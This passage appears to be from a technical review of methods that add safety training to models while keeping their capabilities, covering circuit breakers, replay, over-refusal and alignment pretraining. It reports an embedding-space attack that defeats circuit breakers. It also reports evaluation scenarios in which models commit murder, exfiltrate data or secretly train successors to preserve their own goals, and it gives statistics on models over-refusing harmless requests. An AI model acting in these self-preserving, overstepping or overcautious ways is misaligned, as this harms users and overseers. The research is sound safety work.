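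Training time gives a partial check. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, LORE took 68 minutes to reach 20 per cent robust accuracy at 2/255 and FARE took 86. LORE reached 30 per cent after 185 minutes, and no time is given for FARE. With the ConvNeXt encoder, however, FARE reached 20 per cent in 26 minutes and LORE in 57. Finding the attacks takes much of the computing, so making several updates per attack could improve FARE too, with little extra computing. Running both methods with five updates per attack would show how much the constraint contributes.

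### Early instability and Epsilon-Scheduling

Much of the damage to clean performance happens near the start of training. The new encoder begins as a copy of the reference model, so its clean embeddings already match the reference, while its attacked embeddings may be far from their targets. The first updates are therefore large and driven only by the robustness objective. In Khodabandeh and colleagues' experiments, FARE's clean accuracy dropped sharply early in training, more so with stronger attacks. LORE's embeddings also moved furthest early on, but the multipliers were high then, and the embeddings gradually returned to within the limit.

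Another way to make the start of fine-tuning gentler is to begin with weak attacks. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, studied this for models learning a new labelled task and robustness at the same time. They fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained models, each with a new, randomly initialised classification layer, on five image datasets. The standard method uses attacks of the full target strength from the first step.

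This delayed the model's learning of the task itself. Without attacks, validation accuracy rose from the first pass through the data. With attacks at 4/255, it began to rise only around pass 10 on Caltech (varied objects), around pass 25 on Cars, and after pass 30 on Aircraft (classes that look very similar). The longer the delay, the further final clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning, with a correlation above 0.9.

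Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, sets the attack strength at time t to

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le t_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\dfrac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1} & t_1<t<t_2\\[4pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t\ge t_2\end{cases}$$

The model trains first on clean images, then on steadily stronger attacks until they reach full strength. The table shows the results for Swin, a vision transformer, with a target of 4/255.

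| Dataset | Clean, fixed strength (%) | Clean, scheduled (%) | Attacked, fixed strength (%) | Attacked, scheduled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 | 73.8 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| Caltech | 80.0 | 85.4 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| Cars | 60.2 | 84.7 | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 72.3 | 82.3 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| Dogs | 61.9 | 72.7 | 26.9 | 24.3 |

Scheduling improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset at this strength. Accuracy under the full-strength attack rose in 21 and fell in nine. The biggest gains came where the standard method had failed outright. With a CLIP vision transformer on Cars, for example, clean accuracy rose from 4.9 to 86.7 per cent and robust accuracy from 3.0 to 58.6. Where the standard method already worked, as on Dogs with Swin, scheduling mostly lowered robust accuracy a little and raised clean accuracy by more. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that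 scheduling raised average accuracy over all attack strengths up to the target.

These results concern learning a new task rather than preserving existing abilities, so they only partly apply to FARE and LORE. With ε = 0 and an unchanged encoder, FARE's loss and gradient are zero, so the initial clean phase would do nothing. Gradually increasing ε afterwards could still help, because weaker attacks move the embeddings less and would make the first updates smaller.

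### Circuit breakers in language models

Training can change a language model's internal representations on harmful text while holding them fixed on ordinary text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, named their version after the switch that cuts an electrical current. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to begin with a refusal, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets it past that beginning. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the representations the model would use to write that answer, whatever the prompt.

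Training uses LoRA updates and two sets of text. For a harmful text x_s and an ordinary text x_r, with r₀ the reference model's representation and r_θ the new model's, the losses are

$$L_s=\max\!\big(0,\;\cos(r_0(x_s),\,r_\theta(x_s))\big),\qquad L_r=\big\|r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The first loss starts near 1 because the two representations begin the same. It reaches zero when they are at right angles, and taking the maximum with zero stops training from pushing them further apart. Zou and colleagues also tried moving harmful representations towards a random vector, but this loss gave a better balance of robustness and capability. The second loss is the preservation term and resembles the penalty on clean drift in the image experiments.

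At step t of T, the total loss is

$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

The preservation weight rises from near zero to α/2, where it equals the weight on harmful text. Unlike LORE's multiplier, it follows a fixed schedule and does not adjust to how far ordinary representations have moved.

The choice of training text also matters. Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so a dataset of requests alone would mainly produce the representations of refusals. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers. Their ordinary texts came from UltraChat conversations and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For Llama-3, they also included refusals to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

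The table gives their results. MT-Bench scores conversation out of ten, Open LLM is an average over standard capability tests, and the last column averages the rate of harmful answers without an attack and under nine kinds of attack.

| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8 |
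| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8 |

The measured loss of capability is very small. An adversarially trained Mistral model scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and 61.2 per cent on Open LLM, but its training recipe was different, so the comparison isn't exact. These two benchmarks are weak measures of over-refusal. XSTest would normally be a good test of that, but its prompts were in the training data, so a good score would not show that the model handles new borderline requests well.

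The robustness figures have not held up as well. In the original tests, an attack that directly optimises the numbers representing the input words succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time on Llama-3 with circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and raised its success rate against circuit-breaker models to 100 per cent. Training had apparently made harmful answers harder to elicit without removing the models' ability to produce them. The attack needs access to the model's internals, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attackers, such as users who can only type prompts. But anyone can run it on openly released models, and for those models circuit breakers preserve nearly all capability but give much less protection than the first tests suggested.

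## Mixing ordinary data into the safety training

Replay mixes ordinary examples into safety training, so that the model keeps practising its old work while it learns the new behaviour. Unlike output distillation, replay trains on ordinary text with the usual loss and needs no reference model in memory:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[-\log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

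Here D is the collection of ordinary text, q_θ(x) is the probability the new model gives a text x, and γ is the weight on replay. The results depend heavily on who wrote the text in D and on whether training uses it from the start.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

OpenAI used replay in 2022 to reduce the alignment tax on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained some models with reinforcement learning alone and others with extra updates on random text from GPT-3's original training data. The second group maximised

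$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first part is the reward r for answer y to prompt x, minus a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from p, the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. The second part is replay of pretraining data, weighted by γ. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, and added the gradients from the two parts before each update.

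The table shows the largest model's scores when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 and BLEU measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
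| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay recovered most of the loss here, and the labellers liked the models' answers about as much as before. Replay helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without such examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained without replay scored 13.1, and the model trained with replay scored only 15.2.

On the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty's coefficient, β, a hundredfold to 2. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD still did not recover, whereas a replay weight of 20 or more restored them. The stronger penalty probably failed because it covers only the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Few of those involved French, so the penalty hardly measured damage to translation, but it limited the changes that the reward was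 meant to produce.

Replay can also undo improvements from fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 31.2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 54.6 per cent, but adding replay reduced it to 29.7 per cent. The largest model lost only about four points to replay. Web text contains many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, which may explain the effect.

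### On-model and off-model data

Besides replaying pretraining text, a developer can now collect ordinary prompts and have a model answer them. The answers are on-model data if the model in training, often called the student, writes them, and off-model data if a different model does. The distinction comes from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), which also counts a student's rewrite of another model's answer as on-model.

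The source of the replay answers determines what the replay loss pulls the new model towards. If the reference model wrote the answers by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected loss is the same cross-entropy as in Learning without Forgetting. On-model replay is therefore a sampled version of output distillation, and its loss is lowest when the new model matches the reference model. If some other model wrote the answers, the loss is lowest when the new model matches that model, so the data meant to preserve the new model's abilities move it away from the reference model from the first step.

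This would do little harm if the other model were better and the student could copy it fully. But a few thousand examples may teach the student the other model's way of reasoning without the skill that made it work.

### Who should write the reasons

To test whether it matters who writes the training answers, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animal welfare. They had GPT-5.5 write 500 requests for advice on matters such as food, pests and pets, and GPT-4.1 gave five answers to each, making 2,500 examples. Every answer was then rewritten to state the welfare reasons more explicitly, by GPT-4.1 in one version of the data and by Qwen3.5-4B itself in the other. They tested the trained models on GPQA's science questions and on 200 new prompts, for which GPT-4.1 rated the answers' concern for animals from 0 to 5.

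The student scored 67.2 per cent on GPQA after training on its own rewrites, and 67.5 per cent after training on rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family. It scored between 57.1 and 60.4 per cent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5, across the animal-welfare experiment and a parallel one on self-preservation. The untrained model scored between 72.7 and 74.2 per cent. A strong teacher therefore did not in itself cause the larger losses. The losses were larger when the student had assigned the rewritten text a lower probability before training, although the teachers differed in other ways too.

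The student's rewrites produced a weaker concern for animals than GPT-4.1's did. GPT-4.1's rewrites also scored higher than those of the larger Qwen model, by 2.03 to 1.65. The difference in capability appeared only on GPQA. On 400 MMLU questions there was no clear gap between student-written and teacher-written rewrites, and on 400 maths problems both kinds of training lowered the score by similar amounts.

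### Replay from the start, afterwards or from another model

The larger experiment trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 examples of reasoning based on a philosophy of impermanence, written by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. A model trained on these examples should give less weight to its own survival. The test placed the model in simulated scenarios where it could act in its own interest by committing murder or exfiltrating data (taking it out without permission), and averaged the rates of murder and exfiltration.

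For replay, de la Fuente and Conmy used Qwen3-32B's own answers to 2,956 generic prompts unrelated to impermanence. These answers made up about 23 per cent of the combined data.

| Training data | GPQA (%) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, the reference model | 70 | about 40 to 46 |
| Claude's examples | 48.0 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Claude's examples, with Qwen's replay from the start | 68.7 | 4.0 |
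| Claude's examples, then Qwen's replay | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Claude's examples, with Sonnet's replay | 38.9 | 1.0 |

Replay from the start recovered almost all of the lost GPQA score and kept most of the new behaviour. This result held over three training runs and was better on both scores than having Qwen write the philosophy examples itself. Using Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 prompts instead made the GPQA score even lower than it was without replay, which would be expected if another model's answers pull the student further from its own way of reasoning. This control was a single run, and it shows only that one strong outside model was unsuitable.

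Much of the damage came from responses that never reached a final answer. The reference model gave a final answer to about 98 per cent of GPQA questions. A version with all its weights trained on Claude's examples did so for only 71 per cent, and replay raised this to 96. A higher length limit would not have helped, because accuracy levelled off well before the limit. The trained model was also less accurate than the reference model on the questions it did finish.

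Another remedy was to exclude from the loss the 5 per cent of Claude's tokens to which Qwen had assigned the lowest probability. This raised the GPQA score from 48.0 to 63.3 per cent, while misaligned actions stayed at 4.3 per cent. Combining this with replay gave 65.7 per cent on GPQA and 14.0 per cent misaligned actions, which was worse than replay alone.

All these capability figures come from GPQA. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test reasoning on prompts similar to Claude's examples, where replay on generic prompts might protect the model less.

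### How later training erodes the new behaviour

When replay came afterwards, misaligned actions returned to about the reference model's level. The late-replay figures come from a separate, earlier run, for which the paper reports a murder rate of 35 per cent in one place and 48 per cent in another. Both are far above the 5 per cent rate when replay was used from the start.

The likely reason is that the loss for on-model replay is lowest at the reference model, which had the old behaviour as well as the old skills. Once training no longer includes Claude's examples, nothing in the loss penalises a return to the old behaviour. The replay prompts don't mention shutdown or murder, but the model uses many of the same weights to respond to those subjects, so restoring its answers to generic prompts can undo other changes too. When the two kinds of data are mixed, any step that weakens the new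 behaviour raises the loss on Claude's examples, so training has to find weights that work for both.

The same erosion can happen in ordinary further training not intended as replay. Model-Spec Midtraining had released two versions of Qwen3-32B with the impermanence philosophy. Both were fine-tuned on Claude's answers, but one had first gone through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on synthetic documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy gave both versions the same further training on generic prompts with student-written answers. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88 per cent of the installed effect, while the midtrained version had lost 39 per cent. If the original training had cut misaligned actions from 45 to 10 per cent, for example, an 88 per cent loss would put them back at about 41 per cent. GPQA scores recovered during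 the same training, so a developer who checked only capability would have seen an improvement. Each curve comes from one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Over-refusal as a gap in the data

Generic replay may not prevent over-refusal, because few generic prompts resemble harmful ones. Suppose the safety data contain 100 harmful prompts with the word "kill", all paired with refusals, and the word appears nowhere else in the training data. A model that refuses every prompt containing "kill" would fit these data perfectly, so training would not correct it.

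Suppose we also add 100 harmless prompts with the same word, such as questions about killing weeds, and pair them with helpful answers. The best a model can do from the word alone is refuse half the time, which gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the choice between refusing and answering. A model that also uses the rest of the sentence can tell the two groups apart and bring this loss close to zero.

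Harmless phrases can also become cues for refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse it may come to associate refusal with the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", which also appear in the request. To find such triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally and securely.

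They then trained a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything. Before training, it refused 3.6 per cent of the cleaned-up prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. Adding generic instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with 80 per cent of the loss weight, reduced this only to 71.4 per cent. The model refused only 45.4 per cent of loose paraphrases that dropped several details, so it refused more often when a harmless prompt was closer to the harmful training data.

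The remedy was to use the cleaned-up prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the ordinary data. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The first four rows show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last two show harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Test | Before safety training (%) | With Alpaca (%) | With matched prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
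| GSM8K, school maths | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| SQL-1K, database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Koala, general requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Sorry-Bench, harmful | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 |

With the matched prompts, the model refused almost no maths problems but complied with a few more harmful requests. It still refused most of the hard set of OR-Bench. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before training, but their table shows no test on which it did. The Alpaca result is also suspiciously bad. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse nearly every maths problem, so a better-tuned mixture might have narrowed the gap.

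### Explaining the refusal

A model can also learn a shallow cue from the answers in the safety data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each safety answer into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for it. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, keeping both parts of each safety answer or only one. A model whose safety examples kept only the reasons answers a question about blowing up a house by explaining that this is illegal and could kill people.

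| Safety answers for Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest (%) | Harmless prompts answered, OKTest (%) | Harmful prompts answered, two tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 and 2 |
| Refusal only | 48 | 44 | 3 and 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 and 6 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4 and 5 |

The prompts in both tests are harmless but worded in ways that sound harmful. Removing the stock refusal increased the answer rate on XSTest by 32 percentage points. Reasons that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than reasons that referred to "this kind of behaviour", probably because they tied the answer to what the user asked for. Harmful answers increased slightly. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B.

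Average scores on six capability tests differed by less than two points between the versions of each model, so the form of the refusal had little effect on general skill here. The large loss of reasoning ability with DirectRefusal came from training on safety data alone. The general instructions in Kim and Kim's mixture may have prevented a similar loss.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

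Models trained with matched prompts and explained refusals still have to choose between answering and refusing. That choice is too coarse for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows this with two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the technically worded request in full and refused the blunter one.

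Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with a reason and a safer alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

$$r = h\cdot s$$

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

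Suppose a dangerous request could get three answers. Full instructions (h = 1, s = 0) get a reward of 0, a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) gets 0.1, and a general explanation (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.6. For a harmless request, the full answer has s = 1 and gets the highest reward, so a needless refusal gets less. However, multiplying h by s lets a higher h make up for a somewhat lower s. If the full instructions were only a mild violation, with s = 0.7, their reward would be 0.7, which is higher than the safe explanation's.

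Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on harmless and malicious prompts about the same. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by over a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, safety stayed level and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

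Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent. GPT-5 did similarly well against o3, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

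These results concern requests near the edge of the safety policy. Yuan and colleagues report no scores for maths, code or other unrelated tasks, so their study shows that safe-completion training reduces unhelpful refusals, but not whether it preserves skill on those tasks. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

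### Alignment data in pretraining

A developer can also do the reverse and mix a little safety data into the ordinary training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and similar texts in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

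Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly training a successor to keep the model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on a second set of questions with no matching documents. Filtering out most text about AI reduced the rates less, to 31 per cent on the first set and 22 per cent on the second.

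The advantage persisted after both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the added documents. Adding documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so the method is practical for developers who already have a pretrained model.

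Average performance on seven common tests fell by at most four percentage points. That is small compared with the losses from DirectRefusal, but with replay, Qwen3-32B lost less than two points on GPQA. Tice and colleagues also targeted a different problem, deception and power-seeking by the model itself, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. A chatbot would still need training on how to respond to users' harmful requests, and the study does not show whether the added documents make that training less damaging.

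## Training on the model's own samples

Safety training can use the model's own answers, just as replay uses them to protect ordinary behaviour. The model answers harmful prompts, and training makes its safer answers more likely, rather than having it imitate refusals from a person or another model. Researchers call this on-policy training because the answers come from the model's current probabilities, known as its policy.

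A refusal from another source has its own vocabulary, layout and way of reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy these along with the decision to refuse. Because cross-entropy is highest for improbable tokens, unfamiliar wording produces the largest losses, even when it is unrelated to safety. The model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so training on the safe samples changes how often it refuses but leaves most of its wording unchanged.

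### Two policies with the same safety score

Suppose the reference model p can respond to a harmful request in three ways. Training p on its own refusals produces policy A, and training it to imitate another model's stock refusal produces policy B.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the request | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refuses and explains why | 0.36 | 0.891 | 0.01 |
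| Gives the stock refusal | 0.04 | 0.099 | 0.98 |
| KL(q‖p), new model first | 0 | 0.86 | 3.06 |
| KL(p‖q), reference model first | 0 | 2.09 | 3.62 |

Both policies refuse 99 per cent of the time, so they have the same safety score. But A keeps the two refusals in their original ratio of nine to one, while B almost never explains its refusals. B is further from the reference model in both directions of KL divergence.

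Policy A's approach is the best possible by one of these measures. Let S be the set of safe answers and p(S) their total probability under the reference model. For any policy q that gives only safe answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p(S)$$

where p(·|S) is the reference model's distribution after discarding the unsafe answers and rescaling the rest. The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals p(·|S). The closest fully safe policy is therefore the reference model with its unsafe answers removed. In the example p(S) is 0.4, so the smallest possible divergence is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. A policy that gave only the stock refusal would have a divergence of 3.22.

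### How much reinforcement learning forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference affects old skills. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in simulation. None of the tasks involved safety.

For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The reward was 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts, but DeepSeek R1 wrote the worked answers for maths and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues kept only the answers with the correct result.

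The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's Pareto frontier, the best performance on old skills at each level of performance on the new one. They measured old skills with six unrelated benchmarks for the language models, including MMLU and a coding test, and with opening and closing drawers for the robot. With reinforcement learning, old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new one improved. With supervised fine-tuning, they declined substantially, most of all when the new skill was maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss in old skills. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on the chemistry answers.

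In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model writes the answers it trains on, and wrong answers count against it. To test which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more methods on the chemistry questions. The first trained the model only on its own correct answers and preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. The second used both correct and incorrect answers from outside models, and the model forgot about as much as with supervised fine-tuning. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own answers. A developer can get much of this benefit by sampling answers from the model, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them.

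### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough for hundreds of training runs. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer "4" to a picture of an 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows the fraction of the variation in forgetting that each measurement accounted for.

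| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) on the digits, reference model first | 0.96 |
| KL(q‖p) on the digits, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs on the digits | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, although it involves no pictures of clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

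Shenfeld and colleagues changed the KL divergence directly to test whether the correlation arose only because reinforcement learning has some other property that both limits forgetting and keeps KL low. For each digit, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the pretrained network's own probabilities, and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results support the view that the distribution of answers used for training matters more than the algorithm.

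Shenfeld and colleagues still don't show that KL divergence on the new task determines forgetting. The program described earlier, which sends harmful requests to a refusing model and everything else to the reference model, is a counterexample because its KL divergence on harmful requests can be very large, yet it forgets nothing. The correlation must therefore depend on how training changes weights that both tasks share, and they say they can't explain that mechanism. They also proved that a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully successful policy, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

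Safety training also differs from their tasks in that it often has to change behaviour a lot. If the reference model refuses a harmful request one time in 1,000, any policy that always refuses has a KL(q‖p) of at least 6.9 on that request. A low divergence could mean that the model is still unsafe, so comparing divergences is useful only between models with the same safety score.

### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

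A developer who already has a set of safety examples can have the model restate them before training. Xie, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, DGR, has three steps:

1. The model receives the reasoning and the final answer from each example separately, and expresses each in its own words.
2. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the instruction instead of carrying it out. The original text stays in place of a rejected rewrite.
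3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then uses the resulting data.

The rewriting brings the wording closer to the model's own, but the content still comes from outside the model. Because the rewriting happens only once, this is not strictly on-policy training.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the reasoning model from the safety-tax experiments, on DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples each, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1's examples include reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT's include a structured assessment of harm. The reasoning score is the average score on four tests of maths, science and general knowledge. The safety score is the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts, some of them jailbreaks.

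| Safety data | Reasoning, original (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safe answers, original (%) | Safe answers, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 per cent on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 reasoning points lost in safety training, which still left a large safety tax. Rewriting STAR-1 raised the reasoning score by only 3.4 points and made the model worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal raised the reasoning score from 47.0 to 60.1 per cent, still below the 68.4 before safety training, but lowered the safety score from 97.0 to 93.9.

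In another experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the share of 600 DirectRefusal examples that the model had rewritten. As the share increased from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent, and the trained model's answers to maths problems became more like the original model's. This supports their claim that the mismatch in wording causes much of the damage. However, accuracy was 16.4 per cent, not 29.0, in a related experiment that appears to use the same 600 original examples, so results may vary considerably between runs. Rewriting can also change what the examples teach, for instance by turning a fixed one-line thought into varied reasoning.

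The best result came from training only small LoRA updates on a compressed copy of the 7B model. With rewritten data, safety rose to 98.7 per cent and reasoning to 59.2, slightly above the original model. With the original data and the same settings, safety stayed at 38.3 per cent, so the model evidently learned almost nothing about refusing. A fairer comparison would have trained this second model for longer or with larger steps until it was as safe as the first.

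Xie and colleagues also found that ten original DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise safety from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent. The model could evidently already refuse, and the examples only made it do so more often. But they also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 100 to 51.8 per cent. The full dataset cut it to 49.8 per cent. The over-refusal results appear to cover only the original data, so it is unclear whether rewriting the data reduces over-refusal.

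### Distilling a steered model at selected tokens

A developer can strengthen a model's existing ability to refuse and use the resulting model as a teacher. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) did this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They found the vector by comparing activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. Adding it at one layer, for every token, produced a teacher that refused 96 to 100 per cent of ordinary requests, including one for advice on cleaning a showerhead.

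Copying such a teacher fully would ruin the model, so SafeSteer copies it only on 50 tokens associated with refusal. To find these tokens, SafeSteer has the teacher answer each harmless instruction eight times. At each of the first few positions in an answer, it compares the teacher's log probabilities with the original model's and gives one vote to each of the 200 tokens whose log probability steering raised most. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the set S, which includes "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

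The student then starts as a copy of the original model and writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At every position t in those answers, the loss is

$$L_t=\sum_{v\in S} q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where q is the student's probability for token v and p_T is the teacher's. This has the form of KL divergence with the student first, but the sum leaves out most of the vocabulary. For a single token, the term q ln(q/p_T) is lowest at q = p_T/e, about 37 per cent of the teacher's probability. The loss therefore moves the student towards the teacher's refusal words without training it to match the teacher exactly.

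Li and colleagues tested SafeSteer on four models. They measured attack success as the average rate of harmful answers across seven sets of harmful questions, and capability as the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, maths and code. These results are for temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Capability before | Capability after |
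|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.64 | 63.18 |

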